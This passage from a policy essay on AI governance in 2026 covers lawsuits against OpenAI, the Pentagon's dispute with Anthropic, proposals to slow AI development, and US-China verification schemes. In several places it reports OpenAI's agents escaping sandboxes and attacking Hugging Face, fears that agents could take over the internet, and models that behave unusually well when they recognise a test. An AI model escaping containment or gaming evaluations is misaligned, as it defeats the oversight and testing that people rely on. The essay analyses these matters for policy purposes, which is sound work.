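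Amodei's comparison with aviation also shows the risk of a regulator relying on the companies it oversees. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than its officials did. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator of frontier AI would depend even more on the companies' knowledge. Private testing adds another risk, because developers who can choose their tester may pick the most lenient one. Amodei would have the government inspect the testers, but it would need its own experts to do that well.

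Newsom's recommendations go further in the direction the Hugging Face case suggests. They would require independent testing during a model's training and development, as well as after its release. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. But the power to order a shutdown would have done little in July. Hugging Face had stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so state officials could hardly have known which company to contact. Earlier testing of the sandbox would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in.

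Opponents worry that licensing protects established companies, because a start-up can't afford to wait for approval. Amodei's threshold would exempt most start-ups, since they don't train models with that much computing power. The proposal would still suit Anthropic, which already does much of this testing. That doesn't make it wrong, but legislators should get cost estimates from companies that would find it harder to comply.

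### Using laws that already exist

The strongest action against OpenAI so far does not rely on any AI law. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta said the law forbids anyone to build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

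The state's main argument about deception is that OpenAI promised secure sandboxes and constant monitoring but did not provide them. The company's published assurances are therefore part of the evidence against it. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

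In Bonta's investigation, OpenAI has already admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. METR's investigation could not have revealed the higher number, because METR had agreed not to look for a wider pattern.

The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing that METR used. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every customer a company misled. If the court did that and found 100,000 misled customers,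 each defendant would owe $250 million.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. His objection has some merit. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. If states sue only the companies that admit to accidents, other companies will learn not to disclose theirs. That is a good reason to require every company to report accidents, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI if it misled the public.

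Other suits concern ChatGPT itself. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they had marketed the chatbot to children while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Boone reports that at least eight states now have cases against OpenAI over harm to its users. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. No court has yet decided whether the states are right.

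The Federal Trade Commission is also using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company violates that order.

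Consumer law can also give some force to voluntary promises, such as the accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September. A company that advertises independent audits and then skips them may have deceived its customers. But companies can avoid this risk by making no promises, and a court would have much less evidence of deception against a company that said nothing about its sandboxes. A legal duty to secure and monitor sandboxes would also apply to companies that had made no promises about them.

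## Who holds governments to account when they are racing too?

Governments can sue AI companies, fine them and demand their records, but they also buy AI models, promote them abroad and use them in war. An official who believes the country is in a race may see a penalty for a leading developer as a national setback. That gives the official a reason to be lenient, so someone else has to oversee the official's decisions.

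The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American networks, has this sort of conflict of interest. Under an order Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models" and are eligible for a voluntary review before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The review could give developers time to fix dangerous flaws. But the NSA also hacks foreign computers, and in April it was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. If the NSA wants to use a model's hacking abilities, it may hesitate to call them too dangerous.

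The Commerce Department decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, yet its head, Lutnick, has argued for making Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The government also collects a tariff on the H200 chips it approves. NPR reported that Trump claimed credit when Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive in November.

Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated reactors. Congress then gave the regulation to a new agency. A similar split for AI would separate the people who test models from those who use or sell them. But both groups would still work for the same president, so the split would not replace checks from outside the executive.

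### "As if we were at war"

In the 1990s the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitisation. A leader presents an issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, the leader can take exceptional measures that people would normally resist. The threat may be real, but once people see the issue this way, they are less likely to ask what a policy costs, who objects to it and when it will end.

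Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) fits this description closely. In the memo, dated 9 January 2026, he wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", so officials had to treat "not moving fast enough" as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He also told them to judge trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". A war eventually ends, but Hegseth gave no end date for the race, and therefore none for the exceptional measures.

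Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". He called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

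Hegseth's order covers chatbots for three million staff as well as AI agents that help plan and carry out attacks. Delay can cause deaths in war, and an old model may be less reliable than a new one. Still, moving fast might be right only for the chatbots. The memo doesn't distinguish between the two uses and contains no evidence on whether speed is right for either.

Hegseth made named leaders answer for the main projects. They report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI, and he also ordered measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions, but none of errors or accidents. These leaders have a forum in Bovens's sense, but they will mostly have to explain delays. Arbel and Tokson expect this kind of pressure to make commanders hand too many decisions to AI agents because the agents are faster. They point to Russia and Ukraine, which both use drones that can choose and destroy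 targets without explicit human permission.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a contract worth up to $200 million, which the Pentagon awarded in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited uses including lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

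The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts of what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers that might compromise its systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which treated the company as essential even though the first threat treated it as a danger to national security.

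Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here."

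Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
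| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless, since Anthropic was able to respond later |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The results are less contradictory than they look. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the Californian ruling on the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But they disagreed with it about the Pentagon's motive, which matters more for other critics of the government.

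One designation therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and its petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

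The security designation helped the Pentagon act before anyone outside could examine its reasons. The Pentagon skipped advance notice by claiming urgency. Hegseth sent congressional committees the letters the law requires, but he didn't tell them what milder measures he had considered. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The full justification that Judge Rita Lin in California finally saw was a four-page memo Michael had written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

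### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders should control the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, which is impractical during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

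The appeals court was also worried about future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each one through training, so it could change how the model behaves without needing a secret switch. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But that describes every large AI model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect.

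Anthropic replied that it knew its own models' weaknesses. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated how much AI could do with data about Americans. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company cannot see how the military uses Claude, or alter or shut down a model once it is installed, so its limits were contract terms it had no technical means to enforce.

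The Pentagon is right that a company is a poor guardian of these limits. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and Anthropic could drop its restrictions for a larger contract. But "any lawful use" leaves much of the decision to the Pentagon, because Congress has not banned autonomous weapons and many of the rules for them are Pentagon policies. The Pentagon could also have protected its freedom of action by buying from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it had every right to do. The wider punishment discourages the next supplier from raising a similar concern. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, described that supplier's choice as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

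Congress could settle both questions by writing the limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. The EU's AI Act, Constantin points out, does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so a European developer that objected would also have to rely on its contract.

### What Congress can see

Congress can refuse money, change the law and make officials testify. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, will test these powers. It would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, explains that a new command of this kind needs a statute. In a memo dated 30 November, the project's leaders planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December,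 nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

A single commander could be easier to question than a dozen separate offices, which would reduce Bovens's problem of many hands. But former defence officials expect waste and fraud, partly because the command will have its own budget and buying powers (Bot Mutiny, *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026, summarising The Intercept). In *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, Turse (2026) also warns of conflicts of interest. Hegseth has asked Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, to lead a 120-day study of future warfare. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell to the Pentagon and could profit from the study's advice.

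Secrecy weakens Congress most. For the most sensitive military programmes, the defence secretary can limit briefings to the chair and senior opposition member of each of four committees. Those eight people cannot tell voters what they learn, or consult most outside experts about it. Hegseth's AI strategy also has a classified annex, so the public cannot know everything he ordered. Journalists can fill some of the gaps, as Vincent did by obtaining the November memo without an official release. But most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes in October 2025 rather than accept new rules that let officials treat reporters as security risks for seeking unauthorised information.

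Congress finds it easier to question a company. On 3 December senators asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of the company's chips to China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them. According to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he now told the Senate he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, and that lawmakers indicated they would keep investigating.

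In this case rivalry with China encouraged oversight, because smuggled chips could reduce America's lead. But senators who think mainly about the race have less reason to question a Pentagon project meant to increase that lead.

### Inspectors, contracts and weapons reviews

An inspector general investigates a government department from inside and can read classified files, which makes the office one of the better checks on a secret programme. But its independence is not guaranteed. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The defence secretary can also stop an investigation to protect national security, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. Even so, in December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general criticised the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, for sending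 details of a military operation over the messaging app Signal.

Governments can also write safeguards into their contracts to buy AI. A contract can require tests, records and a human decision, and it binds the supplier even when the work is secret. The Trump administration has mostly used contracts to protect its own freedom of action. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) explains that NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed in June, directs agencies to make sure that no company can, without approval, disable, degrade or modify AI that troops depend on. That is a reasonable precaution against a supplier switching off a weapon in battle. But Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that agencies must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration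 policy. Officials could use this requirement against a supplier that merely disagrees with them.

The memorandum's ban on unlawful or unauthorised surveillance mostly repeats existing law. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to rights. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

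The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is supposed to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use. This check can work inside a secret programme because the reviewers have access to it. However, they work for the department that wants the weapon, and in cases of urgent military need its deputy secretary can waive their reviews, though not the separate legal review. Someone who believes the country is always in a race can see almost any weapon as an urgent need. Trump's memorandum also orders the Pentagon to update the directive, as Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

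Congress created a separate Pentagon office in 1983 to check whether weapons work under realistic conditions and to report the results to lawmakers. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to about 46. The remaining staff have to examine AI as the armed forces adopt it much faster than before.

### Cases that never reach a judge

Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it, but if a secret AI system wrongly put someone under surveillance, that person might never find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the people suing could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

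Even people who know they have suffered harm may not get the evidence. After a military aircraft crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the government refused to hand over the accident report because the plane had carried secret equipment. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953 without reading the report, and the widows settled for less than a lower court had awarded them. When the report became public decades later, it revealed maintenance failures but no technical details of the equipment. If a military AI system killed people by mistake, the government could withhold evidence from their families in the same way.

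### Rules that governments make for each other

International rules would at least give other states grounds to object. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to prepare a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. (Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a much narrower promise.)

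The conference works by consensus, so one military power can weaken or block the text. Any rules would also be hard to enforce in secret programmes, since a drone that needs a human's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't. A weak text could still be useful within a country, because legislators could ask whether a new weapon complied with it and military lawyers could cite it in their reviews.

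### China's party and its armed forces

Chinese companies face closer political control than American ones. The Cyberspace Administration, which registers chatbots, is also an office of the Communist Party. After the entrepreneur Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in 2020, officials halted the stock market listing of his company Ant Group within days. A 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work. A Chinese developer that publicly refused to let the armed forces use its model for surveillance would take a far greater risk than Anthropic did.

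None of this makes the party accountable to anyone else. The armed forces answer to the party through a commission that Xi chairs. Under Chinese law, citizens can sue officials over many ordinary decisions, but not over national defence or foreign affairs. Censors limit what journalists can publish about the armed forces, and voters cannot replace the party.

The Chinese Communist Party disciplines its own officials. In 2024 it expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run weapons procurement, and accused him of bribery. Party investigators can probably get into a secret weapons programme more easily than an American court can. But they work for the leaders who set the programme's goals, and they publish little of their evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether an official lost a job for corruption, failure or disloyalty, so an officer who knows an AI weapon is unreliable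 may decide it is safer to say nothing.

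## Can rivals check each other without trusting each other?

Neither American courts nor Communist Party investigators can inspect the other country's weapons programmes. If the two countries ever agree to limit AI, each will need some way to check that the other is complying. American developers face a smaller version of this problem, because any company that slows down will lose customers if its competitors only claim to have slowed down too.

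### The call to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that no single company should set the pace and that democratic governments should decide the rules. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped word it.

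Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He was worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. By "pacing" he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei proposed three steps:

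- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

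The essay also set the condition that American companies could slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). To protect that lead, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment used to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, but even the longer estimates of America's lead are about eight months. Gaining the rest would require a longer lead or China's agreement, but the export controls meant to lengthen the lead make China less likely to agree.

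Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman promised similar outside oversight of OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But within ten weeks of the essay, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released new flagship models. The companies may have trained these models before September, so outsiders can't tell from the releases alone whether anyone slowed down. They would need access to the companies to learn much about the pace of development.

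In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of others. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it.

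Karpf is right that the evaluators need legal backing, and Amodei included them in the law he proposed in November. It is harder to judge whether the plan is a bid for advantage. A slowdown would help the leading company stay ahead, but that company would also have the most to lose if others cheated. Anthropic's behaviour when pacing makes it lose the lead will be better evidence than the essay.

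Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. The passage Bauschard quotes mostly avoids this problem, because Amodei warns there that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily.

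Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that America seeks "technological hegemony in AI". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. This is a fair description of the plan, though Amodei would say that America can't risk slowing down without a lead. Stan points out that the ministry responded to a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

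### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

American competition law also discourages companies from slowing down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. A promise by four companies to improve their products more slowly looks much like a cartel's promise to produce less. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

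Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. An American engineers' association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering made buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the ban in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies can also misuse joint safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

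On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to act together, and a court may not treat an opinion such as "I agree with Dario" as a promise. The new models released that autumn also make it harder to argue that customers lost anything. But if the case goes ahead, the subscribers' lawyers can demand the companies' private messages, and that prospect alone may stop executives from talking to each other.

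Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Sharing a method for detecting deception in models is fairly safe, and so is inviting outside evaluators if each company decides to independently. Companies can also lobby Congress together for a law that would slow them all down, since the courts protect joint lobbying even when its aim is to reduce competition. Agreeing on how fast to improve their models would be much riskier.

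The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators had given similar guidance in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by properly sharing information about cyber threats. But guidance doesn't bind private citizens, so the chatbot subscribers could still have sued. An exemption could have stopped them, but it might also protect companies that used a safety meeting to discuss prices or shut out a smaller rival.

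Guidance can also change with the government. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) mentions the argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. Similarly, in 2019 Trump's Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the administration wanted. It dropped the investigation months later.

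A law that set the pace would avoid most of these problems, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Anton Leicht thinks that if even one major developer refused, the world would face almost as much risk as it would with no agreement. Trump has shown little interest in such a law.

Legislators would also have to define a slow pace. Leicht suggests they could define it by what models can do, how much computing power goes into developing them, or how companies divide their resources between running current models and building new ones. Evaluators could check computing power from a company's records, but they would have to test what a model can do, and the company could dispute the results.

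### A telephone line for AI accidents

Washington and Beijing have begun with a less ambitious aim. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

After Trump and Xi met later that week, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which is due to meet by November. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The fact sheet also gives only the American account of the agreement.

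The governments may have gone a little further in Shenzhen in November, where they reportedly discussed "minimum guardrails" and keeping humans in military decisions. Without a definition, "minimum guardrails" could mean anything from labelling fake videos to limiting the size of new models. The military commitment could be broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But an officer who approves a target every few seconds on a computer's advice could arguably satisfy it.

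Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during a war with Egypt, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft taking off nearby were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the planes were joining the war.

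A hotline only works if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. For the AI channel to work, the two governments would still have to settle several details:

- what kind of incident requires an alert, and how soon;
- which office in each country sends and receives alerts, and whether its staff work through the night;
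- what the sender must disclose, such as which model was involved and how to recognise its traffic;
- what the receiver must do next, for example confirm the alert and wait before retaliating.

Governments have written rules like these before. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident for two days, until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted a convention that requires a country to promptly report the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident that could release dangerous radiation across a border.

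AI accidents are harder to notice than radiation. OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and California's law didn't require it to tell the state. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers instead, American officials could have known less about the attack than the hospital did, and their silence might have looked like guilt. An alert system between governments therefore needs good incident reporting within each country.

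### What inspectors could count

A slowdown would need much stronger checks than an alert system, because each side would have a reason to cheat. Verification can make up for a lack of trust if it makes the expected loss from cheating greater than the expected gain. Suppose a government would gain G by cheating unnoticed and lose L if its rival caught it and started racing again. If the chance of being caught is p, the expected loss is greater when pL > (1 − p)G, or p > G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching a cheat. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need a better than 90% chance.

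People who think the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world need almost perfect verification before they can accept a deal, while those who expect a lead to bring only a larger market share can accept much weaker checks.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, covers both methods that a country can use alone and methods that need its rival's cooperation. Satellites and spies are in the former group, while inspections are in the latter. Scott Singer, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment article with Leicht, calls the science of verification "nascent", so most of what follows is a plan and not a working system.

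| What to check | How | Who could check | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, location signals | Exporting governments, joint inspectors | Smuggled chips and chips made in secret |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Intelligence agencies, joint inspectors | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Large training runs | Records from the chips, partial repeats of the training | Joint inspectors, embedded evaluators | Training on undeclared chips |
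| Test results | Sealed tests on a neutral computer | Government testers from both countries | A stronger model that the developer keeps back |

Chips are the most promising place to start because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A chip's reply time could also help prove where it is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If someone moved the chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make the signal travel faster, but could extract the chip's secret key and have another device in Singapore answer for it.

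Such checks are less useful for chips that China makes itself. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because if the United States stops selling chips to China, Chinese developers will rely more on domestic chips, which American officials can't easily count. Selling China more chips with location checks would make its computing power easier to monitor, but would also increase that power.

Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellite images can show the buildings, the cooling equipment and the power lines. A site with 10,000 chips needs only 14 megawatts and could pass for a factory. But if a frontier model takes 100,000 chips three months to train, the smaller site would need two and a half years. A secret project of that size would fall far behind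 unless everyone else had slowed down too, as they would under a successful agreement. Better training methods would also help the hidden site. If they cut the computing needed by two-thirds, it could finish in ten months.

Rivals may be able to see a data centre but not tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of how it trained each model, including the data and copies saved along the way. Inspectors would pick some chips, read their fingerprints and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched the record.

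Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 5% of them to train a forbidden model. Inspectors who check 60 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the misused chips. If the country uses only 0.5%, they need to check about 600. These figures assume that the fingerprints are reliable and that the inspectors can choose from all the country's chips. They would miss any chips in an undeclared warehouse, so Shavit's method also depends on tracking chips from the factory.

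Test results would be easier to exchange, but inspectors would learn less from them. American and Chinese testers could each bring secret questions to a neutral site and run them on the other country's models. The tests could show that a released model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but the developer might still have a better model that it hasn't released, or the tested model might have recognised the test and behaved unusually well. Governments might also refuse to share tests of hacking or weapons skills, because a rival could learn something useful from the questions.

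### Where arms control stops helping

The United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces for years without trusting each other. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could keep under covers to hide their design. Shavit's method similarly aims to let inspectors learn how large a training run was without learning how to copy the model.

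A ban without inspections can be worth very little. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

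AI is more like biology than missiles in some ways. A laboratory can work on vaccines or weapons with much of the same equipment, just as a data centre can run a medical chatbot or train a hacking agent. Models are also much easier to copy than missiles, so a country that deletes one in front of inspectors may still have a copy on another disk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a better precedent for inspecting companies. Its inspectors visit private factories that make ordinary products, under rules meant to protect trade secrets. China has accepted many of these inspections, so it doesn't reject foreign inspectors on principle. But these inspectors know which chemicals to look for, whereas nobody has agreed which AI models or training methods are dangerous.

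Nuclear agreements also worked best when the two sides were roughly equal, because both could accept the same limit. Today, an equal limit on computing power would restrict the United States much more than China. A limit that let each country keep what it has would make America's advantage permanent, and Chinese officials already accuse Washington of wanting this.

Negotiations can also take years. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on the first START treaty in 1982 and signed it in 1991. A method for checking today's chips and training runs might be useless nine years from now.

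Catching a country cheating doesn't make it stop. For years the United States accused Russia of building a missile that a 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The threat of a new race can deter a country from cheating, but only if the country would be worse off in that race than under the agreement.

### How much to ask for

Supporters of a verified slowdown want to start working on one now. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share AI research, which could help them keep AI under human control while they compete. Beijing has rejected a slowdown so far, but Singer thinks Chinese leaders may change their minds as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. josefely imagines governments combining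 the available checks after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm them.

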